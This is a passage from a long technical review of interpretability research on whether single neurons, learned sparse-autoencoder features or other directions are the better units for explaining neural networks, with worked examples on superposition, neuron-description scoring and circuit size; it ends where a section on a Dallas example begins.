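Removing the more selective units did little or no extra damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The team also found that networks relied more on single units if they had memorized their training data, and less if they performed better on new images.

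It is hard to draw a broad conclusion from this because the index measures selectivity for the classes in the dataset, and Morcos and colleagues say that they did not examine selectivity for features. A neuron that detected wheels perfectly would fire on cars, lorries and buses, so its score would understate how selective it is for wheels. The damage is also averaged over all classes, which can hide a loss on one class, such as the scene classifier's loss on ski resorts when its snow unit is removed.

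Removing a single unit is also an imperfect test of its importance, because other units may take over. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that in one follow-up study, removing many units together suggested that selectivity was beneficial after all. It adds that removing single units from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested whether networks need class-selective neurons by adding a term to the training objective that penalized class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. This is stronger evidence than the ablation result, because a network that never had selective units cannot be relying on spare copies of them. It shows that image networks can do without class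 detectors. Experiments on ordinary networks are needed to tell whether they use the ones they develop.

### Superposition in a toy model

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks spread concepts across neurons, instead of using one neuron for each, because there are more useful concepts than neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in very small networks, where they had chosen all the features and could see exactly how the network stored them.

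The input x is a list of features, each of which is zero most of the time. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The matrix WᵀW contains the dot products of these directions, which measure how much each feature leaks into the others. The vector b is a learned bias. Training reduces the squared difference between the input and the output, with a larger weight on more important features.

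Suppose there are three features and only two dimensions to store them in. Three directions at right angles to each other won't fit in a plane, but three directions at 120° will: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. With b = 0, the network then does the following:

| Features present | Before the ReLU | Output |
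|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is present alone, it adds −0.5 to each of the others, but the ReLU sets these negative values to zero and the output is correct. When two are present, each halves the other. When all three are present, they cancel out and the output is zero.

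The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. Suppose the features are always 0 or 1, matter equally and occur independently, each with probability p. The squared error from dropping a feature is 1 whenever that feature is present, so the average error is p. The triangle's squared error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so its average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

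| How often each feature is present | Average error, three features at 120° | Average error, third feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.010 |

If features are common, dropping one works better. When each feature occurs 1% of the time, the triangle's error is more than 60 times lower, because two features almost never occur together. Many concepts in text are much rarer than that. For example, Hebrew text and DNA sequences are both rare, so a model that stores them in overlapping directions will seldom have to handle both at once.

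This trade-off requires the ReLU. Without it, a feature that occurred alone would cause an error of 0.5 on each of the others, and dropping the third feature would always be better. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks. Their linear networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions, however rare the features were. Their networks with a ReLU did the same when features were common, but began to store features in overlapping directions as the features became rarer.

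The networks can also deal with small positive leaks. With five features in two dimensions, the directions form a pentagon, and neighbouring ones have a dot product of about 0.31. A negative bias subtracts a little from every output, which removes some of the leakage, and the network lengthens its feature directions to make up for the loss. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could in principle store far more features than it has neurons, with little interference.

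In the triangle, the first of the two stored numbers is 1 when the first feature is present and −0.5 when either the second or the third is. Someone looking only at that number would see it respond to all three features and could not tell the second from the third. The two numbers together identify any single feature. If real neurons behave like that first number, many of them will look like arbitrary mixtures of features when researchers study them one at a time, however carefully.

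Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and they suspect that some of the neat geometry occurs only in the toy model. The best-known example in a real network was the InceptionV1 car circuit, which Cammarata now interprets differently.

The toy model also has no nonlinearity on its stored numbers, so they could be rotated without changing the output. In this respect, they resemble the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream more than its MLP neurons. Overlap is likely in the residual stream even if every neuron encodes a single concept. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and each adds its own output vector to a stream with only 4,096 coordinates. If most of those vectors mean different things, the stream must hold many more meanings than it has dimensions. Researchers can therefore accept superposition in the residual stream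 and still disagree about whether it occurs in the neurons.

### Learned features compared with neurons

The most influential evidence about MLP neurons in a language model came from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, then trained sparse autoencoders to describe the activations of those neurons. In symbols, with x for the layer's activations,

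x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is, and training keeps most of the f values at zero. The main SAE had 4,096 features, eight for each neuron.

One author then rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. A perfect score was 14 points: 3 for the rater's confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the strongest activations fit it, 3 for how well the effects on the next token fit it, and 3 for how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

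Some of the learned features had no closely matching neuron. For a feature that responded to Hebrew script, the most similar neuron had a correlation of only 0.1, and the team searched for any neuron with Hebrew among its top examples and found none. Someone who studied only this model's neurons would probably not have discovered that it handles Hebrew separately. The feature was not an accident of one training run, because the SAE for a second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar Hebrew feature, with a correlation of 0.92.

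Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and measured how many neurons each feature involved. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the features, and two to ten neurons accounted for another 4%. The other 92% were spread over many neurons. But Nanda also found statistical evidence that the features aligned with individual neurons more than with arbitrary directions.

It is unclear how far this applies to other models. A one-layer model with 512 neurons does all of its MLP processing in a single step, so it may need to use each neuron for more purposes than a large model does. The rating also covered the whole range of activations, because Bricken and colleagues thought that polysemantic neurons often appear to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues give most weight to strong activations, because those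 have most of the effect. The median neuron's score of 0 in the one-layer model and the finding that 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function could therefore both be correct.

A single rater is also weak evidence for a general claim about what people find interpretable. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) describes three experiments on image classifiers with 481 participants. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned feature, next to nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right half the time.

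In the first experiment, some questions were too easy. If all the activating images showed fish and all the contrasting ones showed monkeys, a participant could answer correctly by ruling out the monkey, without noticing what the neuron responded to. The later experiments used contrasting images from similar categories where possible.

| Experiment | Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned features |
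|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Second, similar categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Third, similar categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned features outperformed neurons in every experiment, and in the second and third, people did better with features from later layers. For neurons, there was no significant trend with depth. The learned features also mattered at least as much as the neurons to the networks' decisions, so they were not just clear patterns that the networks didn't use.

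But people also did much better than chance with neurons. Their score was close to the roughly 75% they would have gotten by recognizing the pattern in about half of the questions and guessing on the rest. This result fits neither the view that most neurons respond to a jumble of things nor the view that researchers can't do better than neurons.

The comparison is also limited because Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, which builds activations only by adding patterns together, rather than an SAE. For each neuron, they found ten patterns in the images that activated it most and chose the pattern that was most often the strongest. This is a good way to test whether a neuron mixes several patterns, but it doesn't test a set of features meant to describe a whole layer.

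*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variation, while accounting for as much with single neurons takes 2,782.

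That gap is guaranteed, because the method chooses principal components to capture as much variation as possible. Dey and colleagues' removal experiments are more informative. In most layers, removing the top components reduced the network's accuracy more than removing the neurons that varied most. In a user study, people also found the most important components significantly more interpretable than the most important neurons.

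The rotation experiment, in which rotation made the units worse at matching concepts, also used AlexNet. The two results are compatible because neurons can match concepts better than random directions but worse than directions an algorithm has selected for the purpose. Neurons can beat random directions because the nonlinearity gives each neuron its own role. People who cite the rotation experiment in favor of neurons are often answering a different question from those who cite Dey and colleagues against them.

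### Polysemanticity without superposition

Dey and colleagues' result also shows why spread-out concepts are not proof of superposition. A layer never has more principal components than neurons. If each component stood for one concept, the concepts would be spread over many neurons even though the layer had enough neurons to give each concept its own. A researcher could then recover them all by rotating the activations. With superposition, no rotation can separate the concepts, because there are more of them than neurons.

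In the 2024 post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Lawrence Chan lists several ways for a neuron to respond to unrelated things without superposition. One is imperfect training, which may leave a network with a solution that works well enough but mixes features unnecessarily. If two features rarely occur together, training puts little pressure on the network to separate them.

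A neuron may also represent a combination of two things because they tend to occur together in the data. The link may be hard for a person to notice, for example when photographs of two subjects usually come from the same kind of camera.

A third is that the calculation itself may need a mixture. Suppose a network has to multiply two numbers, x and y. It can use the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

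and approximate the squares with a few neurons. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Some of the neurons will respond to x + y, so they fire when either number is large. A researcher who expected one neuron for x and another for y would call them polysemantic, but the sum is exactly what the network needs. There are only two quantities here, so there is no shortage of neurons.

Bricken and colleagues found a fourth cause when they tried to remove superposition. They trained language models in which very few neurons, sometimes only one, were active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a model with one neuron that can only be on or off. Four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each has its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A perfectly, but in the other three-quarters of cases it can only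 give three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model therefore does better when its neuron represents two unrelated things. This discouraged researchers who hoped to redesign networks so that each neuron would represent only one thing.

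Cammarata's recursive generalization would be another cause of polysemantic neurons. Chan thinks superposition probably explains a substantial fraction of them, and says he has no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in real models.

Some features may not be directions. If a direction stands for a concept, increasing the activations along it should give more of the same concept. Researchers at the company Conjecture multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 and found that this could change the model's answer, in one case from "cougar" to "fire screen". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that larger activations can switch neurons in later layers on or off. This is a problem for treating directions, including single neurons, as the basic unit.

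### Faults of sparse autoencoders

The case for learned features depends partly on how good SAEs are, and they have several known faults. The first is that they miss some of the information in the layer's activations. When Bricken and colleagues replaced those activations with their main SAE's approximation, the model kept 79% of the benefit it got from the layer. With their largest SAE, which had 256 features for every neuron, and a looser penalty on active features, it kept 94.5%. They warn that such percentages probably overstate how well the method works, because a transformer with a much smaller MLP layer could reach similar ones. Neurons don't miss any of this information, since their activations are the layer's actual output.

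Another fault is feature splitting, where a larger SAE divides one feature into several. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to strings that turned out to encode ordinary text. Still larger SAEs had more, and one had over a hundred features mainly for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that there may be no correct number of features. If so, finding more features than neurons doesn't by itself confirm superposition, because the number of features depends on the size of SAE that researchers choose.

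Splitting can also make a feature miss cases it should detect, a problem that David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024 and called absorption. For example, a feature may seem to detect words that begin with "s" but fail to fire on "short", because a separate feature for "short" fires instead. SAE training rewards using as few active features as possible, so it favors activating only the specific feature over activating both. A researcher who relied on the general feature would miss these exceptions without any warning.

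An SAE can also produce apparently meaningful features from a network whose weights have been shuffled. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a shuffled version of their transformer. When a language model wrote and tested descriptions of the features, those from the shuffled network had a higher median score than those from the real one. Many of the shuffled network's features fired on a single token, which is easy to describe. The human rater preferred the features from the real network, so the automated scores alone could have been misleading.

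SAEs have also done poorly against simpler methods. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts in text. A better method was to take a model's average activations on text that contains a concept and subtract its average on text that doesn't. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported the same year that linear probes, classifiers trained on a model's activations, were better than SAEs at recognizing harmful requests. The team also gave SAE research a lower priority.

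These results weaken the case for SAEs, but they don't strengthen the case for single neurons, because linear probes and differences between averages both use a direction with weights on many coordinates, as one would if concepts were spread across many neurons. Arora and colleagues provide better support for neurons with their finding that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features. The simple methods also require a researcher to collect examples of a concept first. Researchers could have used them to find a direction for base64, but nobody would have thought to look for one that distinguishes base64 strings encoding ordinary text.

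## How well a neuron's description predicts when it fires and what it does

Researchers can test part of this disagreement. If a neuron stands for something, one person should be able to describe that thing in a sentence, and another should be able to predict from that sentence alone when the neuron will fire. Even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to describe by hand, so researchers have other language models write the descriptions and make the predictions.

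### Writing and scoring a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. It has four steps:

1. The researchers run a model over a large body of text and record how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
2. They show the passages with the strongest activations to a second model, the explainer, which writes a short description.
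3. They give the description and some test passages to another model, the simulator. It can't see the real activations, and predicts a value from 0 to 10 for each token.
4. They compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two sets of numbers. If a is the real activation on a token, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all the tokens, then

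r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relationship to it. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on "Titanic" and weakly on "port":

| | The | ship | Titanic | left | port | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "the Titanic" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
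| Predicted from "harbours" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The description "the Titanic" loses almost nothing for missing the weak activation on "port", while "harbours" predicts that activation but scores zero because it misses the strong one. The score therefore mostly reflects strong activations, even when it includes weak ones.

In 2023 OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The results were poor, with only about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure, though more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, so some low scores were due to a poor description rather than a neuron that is hard to describe.

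High scores could be misleading too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. They had a model write sentences containing words that fit each neuron's description, and collected real text on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the text they fired on matched their descriptions. One neuron, described as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

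Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so the neurons may have fired only weakly on some of the text that didn't fit their descriptions. Weak activations can't explain the other error, in which a neuron didn't fire on a word its description covered.

OpenAI's scoring method rarely catches a description that is too broad. OpenAI scored each description on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The description would therefore usually get a perfect score, although it is wrong about 2001.

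In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce improved the descriptions by generating more candidates. They described every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. Their explainer wrote 25 candidates for each description, and they kept the one with the highest score. They trained a small model to act as the simulator, which brought the total cost down to about $0.05 per neuron.

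Candidate descriptions of the same neuron could get very different scores. For neuron L31/N8883, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A researcher who had seen only the first description might have called the neuron uninterpretable.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for those of a human expert. The explainer model generated 25 descriptions per neuron and the expert tried only about three, so the higher score doesn't show that the model was better at interpreting neurons. The researchers had also trained the simulator, which predicts a neuron's firing from its description, on machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had no such training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's, so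 the scores depended heavily on the choice of simulator. The 0.61 average is not directly comparable with the 0.15 that OpenAI reported for GPT-2 XL.

### Goodfire's three tests

In a November 2026 study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it, instead of only reading a list of the passages that activate it most. They then gave the description to a judge model and tested whether the judge could use it to detect when the neuron fires, simulate its activations and write text that activates it.

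For detection, the judge read a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the test mixed passages that activate the neuron with random text. Random text makes this easy, because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's concept. For example, a judge who knows only that a neuron is related to ships can tell a passage about the Titanic from a recipe. Passages about other shipwrecks would test the description's precision much better.

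The 95% accuracy would also be less informative in ordinary text, where most neurons rarely fire strongly. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires, and the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000. Out of a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron, but would also flag 49,950 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. The description would still be useful, since a flagged passage would be almost 19 times as likely as an average one to activate the neuron, but it couldn't replace measuring the activation.

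To test simulated activations, researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in activations simulated from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The test is more meaningful than correlation because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model's predictions more.

However, the 73% is a share of the most damage the procedure could undo, not of all the damage from ablation. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the procedure could undo at most 0.008 of that, recovering 73% would undo about 0.006 and leave 0.004. The result also covers only the range of high activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that descriptions are most precise. And because the percentage is an overall figure, the descriptions of some neurons can recover very little.

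The judge also used the descriptions to write new text, some of which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. *COSY* had done something similar for image networks, generating pictures from a description and measuring the neuron's response. A description is unlikely to pass this kind of test by luck, and the result doesn't depend on a favorable choice of test passages. Passing shows that the description captures something that strongly activates the neuron.

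But this test can't show that the description is complete. If a neuron fires on both cake recipes and chemistry instructions, a writer given a description that mentions only cakes could still produce a recipe that activates the neuron more strongly than any earlier text. A writer can also pack a passage with more references to a concept than ordinary text would contain, so the neuron's response to that passage may be a poor guide to what it does in normal use.

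Together, the tests are strong evidence that short descriptions can capture much of what these neurons do when they fire strongly, but they don't show whether neurons are better units than learned features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found SAE features much more interpretable than neurons, even when it kept only the most active neurons. The explainers of 2024 were weaker than Goodfire's agents, so someone would need to repeat the comparison with those agents describing both neurons and features.

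### Weak activations and broad concepts

The share of neurons that pass a test depends on which activations count. Cammarata's Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose researchers run a million passages through the model and record this neuron's highest activation in each. With invented counts, the results might look like this:

| Activation, as a share of the neuron's maximum | Passages | About the Titanic | About the Titanic, other voyages or steam engines |
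|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 50 | 49 (98%) | 50 (100%) |
| Above 50% | 200 | 180 (90%) | 198 (99%) |
| Above 20% | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 1,700 (85%) |
| Any clear activation | 20,000 | 1,000 (5%) | 9,000 (45%) |

The Titanic is the subject of 98% of the neuron's strongest activations and 5% of all its activations. This share is the neuron's precision as a detector of the Titanic. Researchers call the same share recall when they score the description instead of the neuron.

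A broader description covers 45% of the passages on which the neuron fires, up from 5%, but it also covers many more on which the neuron doesn't fire. If the million passages include 1,100 about the Titanic, the neuron fires on 91% of them. If they include 100,000 about the Titanic, other voyages or steam engines, it fires on only 9% of those, so predicting that the neuron will fire on any such passage would usually be wrong.

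The type of cut-off matters as well. A cut-off at the 97th percentile would keep 30,000 passages here, more than the 20,000 in which the neuron clearly fires, while one at half the maximum would keep only 200. Cammarata notes that percentiles are more common, but is wary of applying one standard to every neuron, because neurons differ in how often and how strongly they fire.

Researchers can ignore the weak activations if the model makes little use of them. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the mixture-of-experts neurons on each pass through the model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%, which supports their focus on strong activations in that model. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that some had to keep far more of their neurons. Models in the Gemma 3 family had to keep from 21.5% (the largest model) to 37.9% (the smallest),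 so a description that covers only strong activations probably misses more in these models.

The average loss can also be small when the effect on a particular behaviour is large. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour they wanted to explain depended on neurons whose activations were outside the top range their descriptions covered. A good score on the top passages would be little help to an auditor investigating such a behaviour.

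*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) avoids choosing a cut-off by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The Titanic neuron's description might give the ship a weight of 8, other voyages 2 and steam engines 1. This predicts how strongly the neuron will fire as well as whether it will, and it includes the weaker responses instead of counting them as errors. However, the description is longer, and someone still has to choose the list of concepts.

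Vague wording also makes descriptions hard to score. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". A description such as "pizza and related food items" might include mozzarella, all Italian food, or both, so the same activation could count as a success or a failure depending on how a judge reads it.

The result also depends on the text researchers run through the model. In the BERT study, one unit seemed to mean different things in different datasets. testingthewaters raises this issue in a reply to Goodfire and points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations nobody has tried. A description that works on ordinary web text may fail on the strange prompts an auditor cares about most.

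### Whether a score measures the description

Many common tests of neuron descriptions don't reliably give bad descriptions low scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes two sanity checks that corrupt the labels marking which inputs fit a description. Many widely used metrics barely changed even when the corruption was severe, so a researcher using one of them could not tell an accurate description from one that was much too broad or much too narrow.

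Another check is to give the simulator a description of a different neuron. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) did this for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, using a newer commercial model as the simulator. The average score was 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so OpenAI's descriptions were poor but did contain information about the neurons.

But Chen also found that a rule that doesn't use the description could score higher than GPT-4's predictions from it. OpenAI's files list the five passages with the strongest activations first. Predicting 1 for every token in those passages and 0 for every token elsewhere gave an average score of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had no access to this order, so it couldn't have used the rule. The comparison shows how much of the score can come from knowing which passages activate a neuron, without knowing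 which tokens in them do.

Other tests have similar shortcuts. In fuzzing, a model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In a large set of stored fuzzing tests for SAE features, passages that didn't activate the feature tended to have more marks than those that did. A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given the number to expect on non-activating passages, reached 96.9% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

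Chen found no evidence that these shortcuts had misranked features in published comparisons, and removing them left one language model's accuracy almost unchanged. Still, a high score means little until researchers compare it with the score a rule could get without the description.

Scores for individual units are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) scored SAE features from two language models while changing the corpus, the sample of activating passages, the explainer or the wording of the description. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the SAE's design did. With three of the four scoring methods, when they drew a new sample from the same corpus, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten only about as much as expected by chance.

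The averages over many features varied much less. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't test neurons, but researchers score neurons in much the same way, so an average over thousands of neurons is probably more trustworthy than a list of the most interpretable ones.

Selectivity is also a poor way to compare neurons that all score near the maximum. In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) studied ten CLIP neurons chosen for high selectivity, and all of them scored almost exactly 1. Bocini therefore added measures of each neuron's effect on the model's output, its stability when the images were distorted, and whether people recognised its concept. An average of selectivity, effect and stability predicted human recognition better than selectivity alone, but ten neurons are too few to say how well this works in general.

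Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tries to prevent these problems by starting with the concept and measuring how every neuron responds to it. To study Python's "for" loop, for example, a program generates prompts containing loops and draws the surrounding variable names, nesting and length at the rates found in real code. A second set of prompts contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment. A third set, of ordinary code, shows how much each neuron normally varies. In simplified form, a neuron's response to the loop is

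response = (average on loops − average on "for" in other roles) / normal spread

If a neuron averages 3.5 on loops and 2.5 on the word in other roles, and its normal spread is 0.5, its response is the difference of 1 divided by 0.5, which is 2. Dividing by the spread makes neurons comparable, because a difference of 1 is large for a neuron that varies by tenths but small for one that varies by tens.

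Wilam then generates a second set of prompts with the same loops in different surroundings. The difference between the two results shows how much noise to expect. Researchers run nine checks before interpreting the result. In one, they shuffle the labels that mark which prompts contain a loop. If the real result isn't clearly larger than the results with shuffled labels, they must not interpret it.

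In tests on the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, changing the proportions of different kinds of prompt typically changed the result more than twice as much as generating new surrounding text did. This is more evidence that a claim about a neuron needs to include the inputs it applies to. The method suits code because a grammar defines every construct, but it would be harder to list everything that might vary around a concept such as deception.

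### From what activates a neuron to what it does

All the scores so far depend on predicting when a neuron fires, which may not reveal what it does. The automated description of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, for example, never mentions John.

Goodfire's simulation test only partly closes this gap. The researchers measured success by the effect on the model's predictions, but the description only had to supply the neuron's activation. The neuron's own output vector determined the effect of that activation, so a description could do well even if it gave no clue about what the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* offers a more direct test, intervention scoring, which measures whether a description explains what happens when someone changes a feature's activation. Intervention scoring worked for some features that the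 usual methods had failed to explain.

Huang and colleagues tested whether descriptions could identify the neurons a model uses for a concept. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", then replaced the activations of chosen neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons encoded the year, the model should answer "2001".

On most tasks, replacing the activations of neurons chosen by their descriptions worked about as well as replacing those of randomly chosen neurons, though descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. The replacements worked far better when the researchers chose neurons whose measured activations followed the concept. This is stronger evidence against the 2023 descriptions than against neurons, because the model did have neurons that carried the concept. But the effective groups still contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues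 found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer as predicted.

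## How many neurons one behaviour needs

A good description of every neuron would be of limited use if each behaviour depended on tens of thousands of neurons. Huang and colleagues had to change hundreds of neurons to alter a year in GPT-2 XL's answers, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons. Because a behaviour might involve so many, most researchers who traced circuits used learned features or much larger parts of the model instead. Work from 2026 found that some neuron circuits are surprisingly small, though the number of neurons depends heavily on what a researcher counts as a behaviour.

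### Measuring a circuit

Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford University, studied a simple grammatical behaviour, subject-verb agreement, in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each test sentence stops just before the verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher score than "has". The researchers measured the behaviour as m, the score for the right form minus the score for the wrong one.

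To test a circuit, they left its neurons alone and set all the others to their average activations. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives this:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means every neuron is set to its average. The researchers then ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others unchanged. Completeness is the same fraction, with m from the reverse test in place of "m with only the circuit". Despite the name, a low value is better, because it means little of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

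Suppose m is 5 in the whole model and 1 when every neuron is set to its average. If m is 4.6 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If m is 1.2 in the model without the circuit, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05.

A circuit has to do well on both faithfulness and completeness because models can have redundant neurons. If two separate groups of neurons could each produce the correct verb, either group alone would have a faithfulness of 1. But removing one group would change nothing, since the other could still produce the verb, so the removed group's completeness would also be 1, the worst value.

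### Why neurons had looked worse than learned features

An MLP block ends with the down-projection, which multiplies each neuron's activation by its output vector and adds up the results. In Llama 3.1 8B, this turns 14,336 activations in each layer into 4,096 output coordinates. Earlier studies that compared neurons with SAE features treated these coordinates as the neurons. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations from before the down-projection, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

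A small example shows why this might happen. A neuron with an activation of 5 and an output vector of (0.4, −0.2, 0.6, −0.4) adds (2, −1, 3, −2) to the block's output. To keep this neuron's contribution, a researcher working with activations needs one number, while one working with outputs needs all four coordinates, each of which also contains contributions from every other neuron. Arora and colleagues' own explanation is that the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, but not on the outputs.

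Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits because of how researchers choose the neurons. Testing each neuron by changing it and rerunning the model would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers instead estimate a neuron's effect from its gradient, which measures how much m would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly.

Gradients can mislead because the effect of a small change may be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. For example, the SiLU function reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, when its input is about −1.28. The curve is flat at that point, so the gradient is zero and the input seems to have no effect, although the output isn't zero. The usual remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several points between two values. This takes longer, and other researchers have found it noisy in deep models.

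Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. For example, SiLU(z) is z times 1/(1 + e^−z), and the second factor is about 0.22 when z is −1.28. RelP holds that factor fixed, so the input's contribution is −1.28 × 0.22, or about −0.28, which matches the function's real output. Where the model multiplies two quantities, as in a gated neuron, RelP gives each half the credit so that their product isn't counted twice. They used this simplified version of the model only to choose the neurons, then tested the circuit in the original model.

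With RelP, about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's total, were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of neurons were as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. Neurons also avoid a problem with SAEs, which only approximate the activations. The SAE circuits could include the leftover error as a unit, and nobody knows how to interpret that error.

But subject-verb agreement is a narrow behaviour. The measure m ignores anything that raises the scores of "have" and "has" equally, so the circuit doesn't need the neurons that help the model expect a verb at all. Neurons outside the circuit are held at their average values, so they can still supply whatever the test sentences have in common. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they leave out the attention blocks, which have to carry information about the subject to the verb's position.

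A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. They reached a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 connections, which is too many to check by hand, even though someone could read 200 descriptions in an afternoon.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

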